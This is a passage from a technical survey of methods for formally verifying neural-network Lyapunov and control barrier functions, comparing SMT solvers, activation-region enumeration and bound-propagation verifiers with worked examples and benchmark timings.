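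The time needed to search for counterexamples doesn't depend only on the number of state variables. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the search took about 760 times as long for the four-state arm as for the pendulum, but only about 85 times as long for the six-state fan.

For a ReLU network with m units, an exact solver may have to check up to 2^m cases, although it can rule out many of them early because they contain contradictions. For polynomials, the worst-case running time of exact procedures grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

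### Where SMT solvers still fit

Vertovec and colleagues report that bound propagation outperforms SMT tools and handles much larger barrier networks, and Edwards and colleagues suggest similar methods to address the scaling problem. SMT solvers remain useful for small networks whose conditions don't fit a specialised verifier, because they can handle formulas that combine a network with sines, polynomials and set-containment conditions without needing a new algorithm for each combination. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), for example, uses dReal for systems with random disturbances. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) replaces known equations in the formula with a model built from a single recorded trajectory. An "unsat" result then applies to the real system only if the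 data were rich enough to determine the model.

*Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) gives the most detailed recent timings, for systems governed by both differential and algebraic equations. For a robot arm with a flexible link, Z3 verified a barrier network with eight inputs and two layers of eight tanh units in 5.35 seconds. A sum-of-squares check of a polynomial barrier for the same arm took 9.47 seconds.

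The network has 153 stored parameters but only four independent trained quantities, and each formula given to Z3 had three to five free variables. Z3 has no exact procedure for tanh, so the check must have used some algebraic substitute. In another example from the same work, Z3 took 247 seconds and the sum-of-squares method took 11.

The other reason to choose an SMT solver such as Z3 is that it is exact. If a condition holds with equality, as it does for cart network B, Z3 can prove the original function valid, while a method with a numerical tolerance would need a more conservative function.

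## Checking ReLU networks region by region

An SMT solver works through the pieces of a ReLU network by setting one unit at a time to on or off. Another family of verifiers lists the pieces first and then checks each one separately, which makes each check much easier. Inside an activation region the network is affine, and an affine function on a bounded polyhedron takes its smallest value at a corner, so V > 0 on the whole region if V is positive at every corner. The gradient is also constant within the region, so V̇ = ∇V · f(x) is a fixed weighted sum of the components of f, and checking the decrease condition involves only the dynamics.

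### Cart network B, corner by corner

The barrier function h = d − v − ReLU(v − 4) has two activation regions, a slow one (v < 4) and a fast one (v > 4). The edge h = 0 is a straight segment in each region, running from (d, v) = (0, 0) to (4, 4) in the slow region and from (4, 4) to (12, 8) in the fast one. As before, the best achievable ḣ is 4 − v on the slow segment and 8 − v on the fast one.

| Region | Corner (d, v) | Best ḣ |
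|---|---|---|
| Slow | (0, 0) | 4 m/s |
| Slow | (4, 4) | 0 |
| Fast | (4, 4) | 4 m/s |
| Fast | (12, 8) | 0 |

None of the four values is negative, so the condition holds along the whole edge.

The state (4, 4) appears twice with different values because h has a kink there. Braking lowers v, so the cart moves into the slow region, where the required distance S(v) has slope 1. The actual rate is therefore −4 + 1 · 4 = 0. The fast region's slope of 2 would apply only if the cart sped up.

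### Mixed-integer encoding

An engineer can also leave the choice of region to an optimisation solver. Suppose a ReLU unit computes y = max(0, z), and z is known to lie between a negative number L and a positive number M. A variable a that can only be 0 or 1 describes the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ma, y ≤ z − L(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. A unit whose z keeps the same sign over the whole domain needs no binary variable, so the program has one for each remaining unit.

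For network B, z = v − 4 lies between −4 and 4. The slope of S is 1 + a, so the best ḣ is 4(1 + a) − v. The inequalities y ≥ v − 4 and y ≤ 4a together give v ≤ 4 + 4a, so the best ḣ is at least 0 in both regions at once. At v = 4 the encoding allows either value of a, so the solver checks both slopes.

The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program, and fixes variables to 0 or 1 only where that relaxation is too loose. With m undecided units, it may still have to try 2^m combinations. The constraints must also be linear, which suits the cart, piecewise-affine systems and learned ReLU models such as those Wei and Liu used. For a robot arm, the engineer has to replace the sines and products in f with piecewise-affine approximations and add their error to the condition, which can make a valid function fail the check.

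### Crossing from region to region

Enumeration avoids this restriction, because it uses linear programming only to find the regions and can check the exact f inside each one. A typical algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a state and record which units are on. This pattern defines a region through one linear inequality per unit.
2. Find the inequalities that form actual sides of the region. Most of them are redundant.
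3. Cross each side by switching the corresponding unit. If the new pattern describes a region with some volume, add it to the list.
4. Repeat from every new region until no unexplored sides remain.

For network B, the search starts at 2 m/s, crosses the line v = 4 and finishes. The algorithm checks only patterns next to those it has already found, so it doesn't have to try all 2^m patterns.

### Barrier functions: the boundary and its kinks

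For a barrier function, the search can skip most regions. A trajectory can leave the set h ≥ 0 only through its boundary, so control invariance depends only on the regions that the boundary h = 0 passes through. One barrier network for a two-state system has a layer of 1,024 units, which could divide the state space into as many as 524,801 regions, but the boundary passes through only 548. An engineer who uses the function in a safety filter must still choose α large enough for the filter's condition to have a solution inside the set.

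Kinks on the boundary need more care when the input is still free. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show why with the diamond-shaped set h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| ≥ 0 and the system

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u. On the upper right side of the diamond, ḣ = −u − 5x₂, so a sufficiently negative u keeps the state inside. On the upper left side, ḣ = u + 2x₁ − 5x₂, so a sufficiently positive u does. The two lower sides also have a suitable input at every state. But at the top corner (0, 1), moving to either side lowers h, and ḣ = −|u| − 5 is negative whatever the input. The set isn't invariant, although the condition holds in the interior of all four regions. In fact, x₂ grows from any state in the diamond with x₂ > 0.2, so every such trajectory eventually leaves.

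Zhang and colleagues derive an exact condition for such states from a version of Nagumo's theorem for sets with corners. Where several regions meet on the boundary, there must be one region and one allowed input for which

- the velocity points into that region or along its edge, and
- that region's own formula for h does not decrease.

Network B passes at (4, 4) because full braking moves the cart into the slow region, where ḣ = 0. The diamond fails at its top corner because ḣ is at most −5 whichever region the cart enters. Entering the right-hand region requires u ≥ 0, which gives ḣ = −u − 5, and entering the left-hand region requires u ≤ 0, which gives ḣ = u − 5.

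### Exact verification against dReal and Z3

To find the boundary regions, Zhang and colleagues divide the state space into small boxes and discard those where bounds on h show that h never reaches zero. In the remaining boxes, they list the possible activation patterns and use linear programs to keep the ones that occur on the boundary. They then solve a nonlinear optimisation problem for each region and each place where regions meet.

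In each problem, the solver searches for a state at which no allowed input satisfies the condition. It can't try every input, so it proves that none works by finding non-negative multipliers that combine the input limits into an inequality contradicting the condition. For cart network A at 3 m/s, the condition requires 0.5u ≥ 3, but multiplying the limit u ≤ 4 by 0.5 gives 0.5u ≤ 2. No allowed input satisfies the condition, so the state is a counterexample.

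The table gives some of the running times. "Darboux" is a standard polynomial test system without an input.

| System (number of states) | ReLU units | Boundary regions | Zhang and colleagues | dReal | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (2) | 32 | 20 | 0.27 s | 1.27 s | over 3 h |
| Darboux (2) | 10 + 10 | 4 | 0.47 s | 7.7 s | 15.8 s |
| Darboux (2) | 64 | 47 | 2.0 s | over 3 h | over 3 h |
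| Darboux (2) | 1,024 | 548 | 108 s | over 3 h | over 3 h |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle (3) | 64 + 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 h | over 6 h | over 6 h |
| Spacecraft rendezvous (6) | 32 + 32 + 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 h | – | – |

In the spacecraft example, a satellite with three thrust inputs has to stay within a certain distance of another. Zhang and colleagues could not apply the SMT solvers directly to this problem, so they report no run times for them. The result shows how large a network the method can handle, but not whether it is faster than the SMT solvers.

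The two methods also check different claims in the obstacle example. The SMT approach checks one particular steering rule, while the exact method checks whether at least one allowed input is safe. dReal rejected one of these barrier networks because the steering rule made h fall at a rate of 1.30 near the boundary. With no steering, h rises slightly at the same state, so the counterexample applies to the steering rule, not the barrier function. A safety filter could correct the steering there.

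The mathematical condition is exact, but the program may not check it exactly. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* points out that the result is a proof only if the solver finds the global optimum of every nonlinear problem, and such solvers often stop at a local one.

### Training for fewer boundary regions

In the spacecraft example, finding the regions took 87% of the time. *SEEV*, which shares two authors with the 2023 work, reduces this time by training networks with fewer regions on the boundary. It penalises differences between the activation patterns of training states where h is close to zero. A pattern is a list of zeros and ones, which has no useful gradient for training, so SEEV replaces each entry with a steep but smooth curve. It also sorts the states into clusters and compares only states in the same cluster, because the boundary would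 be flat if every state on it had the same pattern.

The SEEV verifier moves from one boundary region to the next instead of searching a grid of boxes. In each region, it first checks simple conditions sufficient for safety, and solves the exact problem only if they fail. Any counterexample goes into the training data.

Reducing the number of regions can shrink the safe set, as it does for the cart. *SEEV* reports that its barrier functions kept their quality on the benchmark systems.

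### Why a fixed controller is simpler

The diamond fails at its corner because the input would have to jump from about −5 to about +5 as the state passes the top. If the controller is already fixed and the closed loop f is locally Lipschitz, as the theorem requires, the velocity can't jump like this. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (November 2025) proves that the set is then invariant exactly when every region that the boundary crosses, or runs along, satisfies

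w · f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state in the region, including its edges,

where w is the gradient of h in that region. The places where regions meet need no separate check. If ten regions share a point, the 2023 condition has up to 1,023 combinations to consider, while the new one has at most ten regions.

The simpler condition can also be used to refute a function. If the inequality fails at the edge of a region, by continuity it also fails at nearby boundary states inside the region, so the violation is real. The program first uses an optimiser to look for a violation. If the optimiser finds none, the program uses dReal to try to prove that none exists, so a "verified" result does not depend on the optimiser.

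In tests on four systems with two to six states, the program settled all 24 networks, proving 17 valid and refuting seven. The 2023 method confirmed five of them, ran out of memory on six and left the rest undecided. The new program took between 4 seconds (32 units, two states) and 8.6 hours (two layers of 12 units, six states).

The program finds the boundary regions by bisecting between a state with h > 0 and a state with h < 0 until it reaches the boundary, then following the boundary from region to region. This finds every relevant region only if the boundary is connected. A safe set with a hole, such as the free space around an obstacle, has at least two separate pieces of boundary, and the search would need a starting point on each.

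### Hyperlyve

A Lyapunov function has to decrease throughout a domain, so its verifier must check the whole domain rather than only a boundary. Hyperlyve, by Yarbrough, Wayment and their group at Purdue University, enumerates every region. The first version, from May 2026, handled networks with one hidden layer and searched for the largest V̇ in each region with an optimiser that starts from sampled states. This optimiser is certain to find the maximum only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so a "verified" result was not a proof, although Yarbrough and colleagues called the algorithm sound and complete.

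This also weakens the first version's speed comparison, because Hyperlyve was only searching while α,β-CROWN was attempting a proof. Hyperlyve took 25 minutes to check an 80-unit network with 876,655 regions for a four-state system, and α,β-CROWN reached no conclusion in two hours.

The second version, from November 2026, handles deep networks and replaces the sampling with guaranteed bounds. Yarbrough and colleagues describe these steps:

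1. **Enumerate the first layer.** Starting from a sampled state, the program crosses from region to region. For each new pattern, a linear program finds the largest ball that fits inside the region. If the ball has almost no radius, the program discards the pattern. Otherwise, an algorithm called Quickhull computes the region's sides and corners.
2. **Go down one layer.** Inside a first-layer region, the inputs to the second layer are affine, so its units cut the region along flat surfaces. Regions with different parents never overlap, so separate processor cores can divide them further without exchanging information. The same step repeats for each layer.
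3. **Check positivity.** The program evaluates V at the corners of each final region. Any corner other than the origin with V ≤ 0 is a counterexample.
4. **Check the decrease.** A quick local search looks for a state with V̇ ≥ 0. If it finds none, the program computes a linear upper bound on ∇V · f over a box around the region, then maximises this bound over the region itself, which is often much smaller than the box. If the maximum isn't negative, it splits the box and tries again.

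The program continues after the first counterexample and returns one for every region that fails, which gives the training process more counterexamples to use. For an early version of a Lyapunov function for the Lorenz system, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

The proof that this procedure finds every region assumes exact arithmetic. But the program discards regions below a certain thickness, and a few ReLU units can form a ridge that is very thin and very steep. A fully rigorous version would have to bound the network's behavior in the discarded regions.

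### Hyperlyve's enumeration times

The November paper compares Hyperlyve with two other enumerators, RPM and Relucent, on networks from a verification competition and on its own Lyapunov functions. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and each run had a one-hour limit.

| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, 2 × 64 units | 8 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
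| Lorenz Lyapunov function, 2 × 24 | 3 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 s | 4.8 s |
| ACAS Xu, 6 × 50 | 5 | 39,835 | 350 s | 1,212 s | 8.0 s |
| TaxiNet, 7 layers | 2 | 280,217 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 78 s |
| Rejoin, 2 × 256 | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 940 s |

RPM gives a wrong result on the Lyapunov function because many of the surfaces separating the function's regions meet at the origin. Yarbrough and colleagues deliberately fix the first layer's biases at zero so that the origin is always a corner.

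The paper's headline claim is that Hyperlyve is more than 150 times faster than competing tools. This figure comes from a comparison with the slower of two competitors on one network, ACAS Xu. Hyperlyve was 44 times faster than the other competitor, RPM, and one of the two tools beat it on three of the smallest networks. The results for large networks are more impressive, since Hyperlyve listed 6.37 million regions in 16 minutes. These times cover only listing the regions, not checking a Lyapunov condition on them.

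### Comparison with Fossil, LyZNet and a bound-propagation pipeline

In a second benchmark, each tool must produce a verified Lyapunov function. The pipeline in the fourth column first estimates a region of attraction by sampling and then verifies it with α,β-CROWN. Its time in the table is the sum of these two stages.

| System (number of states) | Fossil | LyZNet | Pipeline | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
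| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo, x₁ up to ±10 (2) | 11.6 s | 225 s | 410 s | 8.3 s |
| The same, x₁ up to ±100 (2) | over 1 h | 175 s | over 1 h | 19 s |
| Pendulum with a neural controller (2) | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz, in a non-chaotic setting (3) | over 1 h | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
| Two-link robot arm (4) | over 1 h | over 1 h | no usable result | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model (3) | 2.6 s | 150 s | not run | 7.0 s |
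| Epidemic model (7) | 642 s | not run | not run | 13 s |
| Epidemic model (10) | over 1 h | not run | not run | 77 s |

The comparison has several weaknesses. It comes from a preprint by Hyperlyve's own developers. The networks differ in size and type. For the first system, Hyperlyve trained two layers of 8 units and the pipeline two layers of 40. The pipeline ran partly on a graphics processor and Hyperlyve only on ordinary cores. The averages leave out runs that did not converge. Most importantly, the tools prove different things. LyZNet and the pipeline certify a region of attraction, while Fossil and Hyperlyve only check that V is positive and decreases on a given domain.

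A third benchmark avoids most of these problems by running three verifiers, Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck (a newer general-purpose tool), on the same trained networks. For the smaller systems, all three finished within 33 seconds, and Vibecheck was fastest on the Lorenz system. For the robot arm, Hyperlyve took 143 seconds and the others reached the one-hour limit. The others also reached the limit on the epidemic models with seven to ten states, which Hyperlyve checked in just over three seconds each. This is good evidence that listing the regions first saves time on small ReLU networks, although all the test networks came from Hyperlyve's own training procedure.

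### Is it enough to check the interiors?

The November paper includes a theorem that V̇ < 0 in the interior of every region is enough for asymptotic stability, so the surfaces between regions don't need checking. The argument is that, by continuity, V cannot increase on those surfaces, although its rate of change may be zero there. A trajectory that never converges would then have to end up circling on these surfaces at a constant value of V. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that a smooth system can't follow such a path because the level sets of V have flat sides and sharp corners.

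This is correct with two state variables, because the surfaces are line segments. A state that moves along a segment without stopping must eventually reach its end, where it would have to turn a corner. With three or more state variables, the surfaces are flat faces, and a state can move in a circle within a face without ever reaching its edge.

A counterexample is easy to build. Let m be the largest of |x|, |y| and |z|, and take V = m + ReLU(m − 1), which a ReLU network can represent exactly. V has a kink all over the surface of the cube m = 1. Near the centre of the top face, let the velocity be

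ẋ = −y, ẏ = x, ż = −(z − 1)² − (x² + y² − 1/16)²,

and further away blend it smoothly into the velocity (−x, −y, −z). In the interior of every region V strictly decreases, and the origin is the only equilibrium. But a state that starts on the top face at a distance of ¼ from its centre has ż = 0 and circles there forever. The theorem is therefore false as stated.

The program's test is stricter than the theorem because it requires a strictly negative upper bound on each region, including its edges, except in a tiny neighbourhood of the origin. If every region passes, V also decreases strictly on the surfaces between them, so no trajectory can circle there. In the counterexample the maximum is exactly zero, so the program would not accept the function. The theorem's flaw does not undermine the published verification results, but a tool that checked only the regions' interiors could accept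 an invalid function.

The strict test makes Hyperlyve incomplete. Yarbrough and colleagues claim that with unlimited splitting it accepts every valid function, but their definition of a valid function allows V̇ = 0 away from the origin, and Hyperlyve can't confirm such a function.

### What defeats the approach

The main obstacle is the number of regions. In the spacecraft example, widening three layers from 16 to 32 units raised the number of boundary regions from 32,937 to 207,405. Even a shallow network can have too many regions. With four state variables, a single layer of 80 units produced about a million.

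Adding state variables also increases the computation needed for each region. A box has 1,024 corners in ten dimensions and about a billion in thirty, so listing corners soon becomes impractical even for one region. Linear programs can check positivity without listing corners, and Yarbrough and colleagues expect them to also be the better way to find a region's sides in higher dimensions.

Difficult dynamics slow down the decrease check. The robot arm took twelve times as long to verify as the Lorenz system, even though its Lyapunov function has about 3,000 regions and the Lorenz system's has about 11,000.

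The approach does not work for energy functions with smooth activations such as tanh, because those networks have no activation regions. The controller can still use tanh, because it is part of f, which Hyperlyve bounds without dividing it into regions. The robot arm's controller, for example, has four layers of 64 tanh units.

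## Checking by bounds and splitting

A third family of verifiers does not use activation regions, so it can also handle tanh networks. These verifiers compute a lower bound on the condition, a number that its value cannot fall below anywhere in a box of states. If this bound is too low to decide whether the condition holds, the verifier splits the box in two and bounds each half separately.

### A grid and a Lipschitz constant

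The simplest bound of this kind combines a grid of test points with a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that a function F changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. If every state lies within r of some grid point, and F is at least Lr at every grid point, then F can't be negative anywhere. With L = 10 and r = 0.01, F must be at least 0.1 at every grid point.

If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, neighbouring grid points can be 0.02 apart, so each axis from −1 to 1 requires 100 points. The full grid then has 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. Straight-line distance requires smaller spacing, which raises the total in six dimensions to about 2 × 10¹⁴ points.

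Using a grid only where it is needed can reduce the computation. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses a grid on the sets of states where the system switches between an original barrier certificate and a locally repaired one. The method bounds a certificate from above on such a set by adding L times the grid radius to the certificate's largest value at the grid points.

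The constant L must itself be proved valid. For ReLU and tanh networks, the product of the norms of the weight matrices is always valid but often far too large. For example, the small network v − ReLU(v − 4) is the cart's speed capped at 4 m/s. Adding the constants of its two terms gives L = 2, although its slope never exceeds 1. Doubling L doubles the number of grid points on every axis, which multiplies the total by 64 in six dimensions.

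*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which studies railway power supplies, checks its neural Lyapunov function with an estimated Lipschitz constant. If the estimate is too low, the required margin is too small and the check proves nothing. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also falls short of certainty, because it samples points at random. It calculates how many points it needs to cover each segment of the state space with confidence 1 − θ. For q segments, the overall confidence is at least (1 − θ)^q, or about 90% for ten segments at 99% each.

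The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks, so in continuous time V̇ usually has no Lipschitz constant and the grid method does not apply. In cart network B, for example, the best achievable ḣ jumps from 0 to 4 m/s at v = 4. The grid method still works in discrete time, because V(g(x)) − V(x) has a Lipschitz constant whenever V and g do.

### Intervals and linear bounds

A single Lipschitz constant must be large enough for the steepest part of the function, so it gives loose bounds where the function is flat. Bounds computed separately for each box can be tighter. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) notes that interval bounds generally improve on Lipschitz bounds.

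Interval bound propagation computes the range of each layer's outputs from the range of its inputs. For the capped speed v − ReLU(v − 4), with v between 0 and 8, the ReLU unit's output lies between 0 and 4. Subtracting the ranges gives a result between −4 and 8, but the true range is 0 to 4. The −4 comes from combining v = 0 with a ReLU output of 4, which occurs only at v = 8.

Linear bounds keep track of this connection, because they remain formulas in v. If a ReLU unit's input z can be anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose its output:

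αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

Here z = v − 4 lies between −4 and 4, so the upper line is (z + 4)/2 = v/2. The ReLU term has a minus sign in the capped speed, so a lower bound on the whole expression needs the upper line:

v − ReLU(v − 4) ≥ v − v/2 = v/2 ≥ 0.

An upper bound needs the lower line, which gives v − α(v − 4). With α = 0 this can be as large as 8, but with α = 1 it is exactly 4. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to a procedure that searches for good values of α.

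In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. To get a lower bound, it replaces each undecided unit with its lower line if the unit's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. It then writes the inputs of those units as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, collects terms and repeats the replacement. This continues until only the state variables are left:

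F(x) ≥ a · x + b at every x in the box.

The right-hand side is smallest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and every other variable is at its upper limit.

Each unit's lines depend on its l and u. Of the simple ways to find these bounds, running the same backward pass with that unit as the output gives the tightest ones. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for one pass with that needed to compute a gradient by backpropagation. The method also works for other functions, given a pair of bounding lines for each. For a sine between 0 and π, for example, the chord lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it.

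### Products

Energy-function conditions also contain products, such as ∇V · f, and a product of two varying quantities is not linear. McCormick's bounds, published in 1976, enclose it between linear functions. Suppose p lies between p₁ and p₂, and q lies between q₁ and q₂. Then p₂ − p and q − q₁ are never negative, so neither is their product, and multiplying out gives

pq ≤ q₁p + p₂q − p₂q₁.

The other three pairings give a second upper bound and two lower bounds. Any weighted average of the two upper bounds is also an upper bound.

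In simple epidemic models, infections spread at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the infected share. The maximum of x(1 − x) is ¼. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, while averaging McCormick's two upper bounds gives ½. After the range is split at x = ½, a McCormick bound gives exactly ¼ on both halves, while interval arithmetic gives ½.

For a piece of width w centred on x = ½, the interval bound is too high by w/2 + w²/4, and the averaged McCormick bound by w²/4. With w = 0.1, the errors are 0.0525 and 0.0025. Both bounds tighten as the pieces shrink, but linear bounds on smooth functions tighten much faster, so they need far fewer pieces.

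### Bounding the gradient

The remaining ingredient is the network's gradient. Li and colleagues represent the network as a computation graph, a list of elementary operations in which each result feeds into later ones, and extend it with the steps that backpropagation would use to compute the gradient. These steps include computing each unit's slope, which is 1 − t² for a tanh unit with output t and either 0 or 1 for a ReLU unit. Further operations take the dot product of the gradient and f(x, π(x)). The result is a single function of x, which the verifier can bound like any other.

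For cart network B, the best achievable ḣ is 4S′(v) − v, where S is the distance the network demands and S′(v) = 1 + step(v − 4). For v between 0 and 8 the step may be 0 or 1, so S′ lies between 1 and 2. The crude bound is

4 · 1 − 8 = −4,

which neither proves the condition nor refutes it. It combines the slope of the slow region with a speed from the fast region. After a cut at v = 4, the slope is known in each half:

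| Speeds | Slope S′ | Lower bound on 4S′ − v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 m/s | 1 to 2 | −4 |
| 0 to 4 m/s | 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| 4 to 8 m/s | 2 | 8 − 8 = 0 |

Neither half can be negative, so the condition holds. A verifier that accepts only strict inequalities would again need the version of B with both coefficients raised by 1%.

A sloped lower bound on S′ would make splitting unnecessary. The line v/4 lies on or below S′ at every speed from 0 to 8, so 4S′ − v is at least 4 · v/4 − v = 0. The mixed-integer encoding of this network contains the same relation. But the two barrier-function methods described below bound ReLU slopes by constants, so they cannot use it.

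### How α,β-CROWN works

α,β-CROWN combines these bounds with splitting, in three stages:

1. **Search for a counterexample.** Starting from a large batch of states, the program follows the gradient towards lower values of the condition and moves any state that leaves the box back inside. If one of them breaks the condition, the program stops and returns "falsified".
2. **Bound the whole box once.** If the bound is positive, the program returns "verified". If not, it keeps the ranges it has computed for the individual units.
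3. **Branch and bound.** The program cuts the box in two and bounds both parts. It discards every part whose bound is positive, cuts the others again, and returns "verified" when none are left. It also continues to look for counterexamples in the smaller parts, where they may be easier to find.

The bounds for different parts don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can compute tens of thousands of them at once. Li and colleagues give this as a main reason the method scales better than SMT solvers.

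Progress depends on which axis the program cuts. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer to cut the side for which |aᵢ| times its length is greatest, where aᵢ is that variable's coefficient in the linear bound. If the bound is 10x₁ + 0.1x₂ + b on a box of width 1 along x₁ and 5 along x₂, the first rule cuts x₂, along which the bound varies by only 0.5, while the second cuts x₁, along which it varies by 10. The second rule does not always do better than the first.

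The program can also split on a unit instead of a state variable, assuming the unit is on in one branch and off in the other. The "β" in its name refers to a technique for using these assumptions in the bounds.

"Unknown" means that the budget, such as a time limit, ran out before every part was decided. The function may be valid by a margin too small for the bounds to confirm, or it may have a counterexample that the search missed. Li and colleagues call the third stage complete, but completeness requires unlimited time and a condition that holds by some margin. If the condition holds with equality at some state, the splitting may never end.

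### Symbolic bounds for ReLU barrier functions

*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applied branch and bound to barrier networks, with linear bounds on the network's value. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* that this approach falls back on interval arithmetic when it multiplies the gradient by the dynamics. Their method keeps the state variables in the formula through that step.

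They use the safety-index sign convention, in which φ ≤ 0 is safe. The method covers the boundary φ = 0 with small boxes and fixes one corner of the input set for each box. On a box, each component of a ReLU network's gradient lies between two plain numbers p and q, because each unit's slope is 0 or 1. A Taylor expansion encloses the velocity between linear functions of the state. If y is one component of the velocity, its product with the gradient is at most

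q · max(0, y) + p · min(0, y).

Both terms are ReLU units applied to y. Replacing y with its linear bounds makes the upper bound on the whole condition a small ReLU network, which a standard verifier can check.

Hu and colleagues tested three simulated robots that had to avoid a rectangular obstacle in a 4 m by 4 m space. The barrier networks had hidden layers of 16, 64 and 16 units. The table gives the share of boundary boxes for which each method proved the condition with α = 0.5.

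| Robot (number of states) | Intervals | Intervals with splitting | Symbolic bounds with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, steered in the plane (3) | 43.7% | 49.2% | 72.9% |
| Point robot (4) | 26.1% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 27.9% | 31.9% | 38.2% |

The symbolic bounds are tighter, but none of these results proves that a set is invariant, since the state could leave through any of the unproved boxes. Some of those boxes contain real counterexamples, and others need to be divided into smaller pieces. For the car, dividing each axis into 100 parts instead of 20 raised the proved share from 73% to 96%. Splitting helped most on coarse grids, raising the share from 44% to 73% with 20 parts per axis but only from 95% to 96% with 100.

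In a separate test on the car with α = 0.1 and no limit on splitting, both splitting methods verified every box within minutes. The symbolic method was not always faster on the largest networks, because interval arithmetic takes less computation per box.

Even with a score of 100%, the check can miss part of the boundary, because the program finds boundary boxes by comparing the signs of φ at the corners of each grid box. If φ is positive at every corner but negative somewhere inside, the program skips the box. Hu and colleagues assume that the boxes are small enough to rule this out. A sound version would discard a box only if bounds on φ excluded zero throughout the box.

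### Smooth networks on a mesh of simplices

Vertovec and colleagues (November 2025) extended gradient bounds to barrier networks with tanh, sigmoid and other activations. The slope of a tanh unit is a smooth bump, which they enclose between two parallel lines over the range of inputs the unit can receive. They then apply McCormick's bounds to the products between layers and between the gradient and the dynamics. They always average the two McCormick bounds with equal weights, though optimising the weights might tighten the result.

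Their pieces are simplices instead of boxes. A simplex is a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three, and a shape with n + 1 corners in n dimensions. The barrier condition usually depends on several variables together, so cutting along one axis at a time may not help much. A simplex can have slanted sides, and the program always cuts its longest edge. A linear bound is also easy to minimise on a simplex because its lowest value is at a corner.

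For each simplex, the program first checks whether the barrier function is negative throughout. If so, the simplex lies outside the protected set and needs no gradient bound. Otherwise, the program compares lower bounds on the barrier condition with zero. If this check fails, it uses upper bounds to look for a counterexample, a state in the protected set where the condition certainly fails. If both checks are inconclusive, it splits the simplex. The mesh therefore stays coarse over most of the domain and becomes fine where the function or the condition is close to zero.

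The six test systems have two to four state variables. They include an aircraft model that must avoid an obstacle and a pole on a cart that must stay within 2 m of the centre. Each row of the table covers one system. All the networks use tanh.

| Hidden layers | Simplices examined | Vertovec and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
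| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

Where dReal finished, it took more than 300 times as long on the same networks. Part of the speed difference comes from the graphics processor, although it was only a GTX 1060 with 6 GB of memory. The SMT comparison does not cover the last two systems.

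Network size alone is a poor predictor of verification time. Verifying the four networks with two layers of 64 units required between 1,432 and 3 million simplices. The largest network required only 9,142, but each simplex took about 16 milliseconds, compared with roughly one millisecond for the smaller networks.

The formula that Vertovec and colleagues check has no condition on the faces of the domain. In the pole-and-cart example, the domain limits the pole's angle to 30 degrees, but only the cart's position counts as a safety constraint. Unless the barrier function is also negative on the other faces, the check doesn't rule out the pole falling past 30 degrees into unverified states.

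In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider existing gradient bounds for networks like these too conservative and propose tighter ones.

### What makes the bounds too loose

A condition combines the network with the dynamics, and each step that drops the relation between them loosens the bound. The term αφ shows this in the tests by Hu and colleagues. On a boundary box, φ is close to zero but not exactly zero, and interval arithmetic adds the worst value of αφ to the worst value of φ̇, even if they occur at different states. For the car, intervals with splitting could prove the condition on 62% of boxes when α was 0.1 and on 45% when α was 1. With symbolic bounds, the share stayed at 70% or slightly above.

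Thin margins are harder to handle. The cut at v = 4 settled cart network B because the kink happens to be at the midpoint of the speed range. If the cart's top speed were 7 m/s, repeated halving would never cut exactly at 4. Some piece would always contain the kink and extend slightly past it, to 4 + t, and its bound would be 4 − (4 + t) = −t. The splitting would never end, even though the function is valid.

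Raising the coefficients by 1% changes the bound to 0.04 − t, and the splitting ends after eight halvings. Splitting on the ReLU unit instead would put the cut exactly at the kink.

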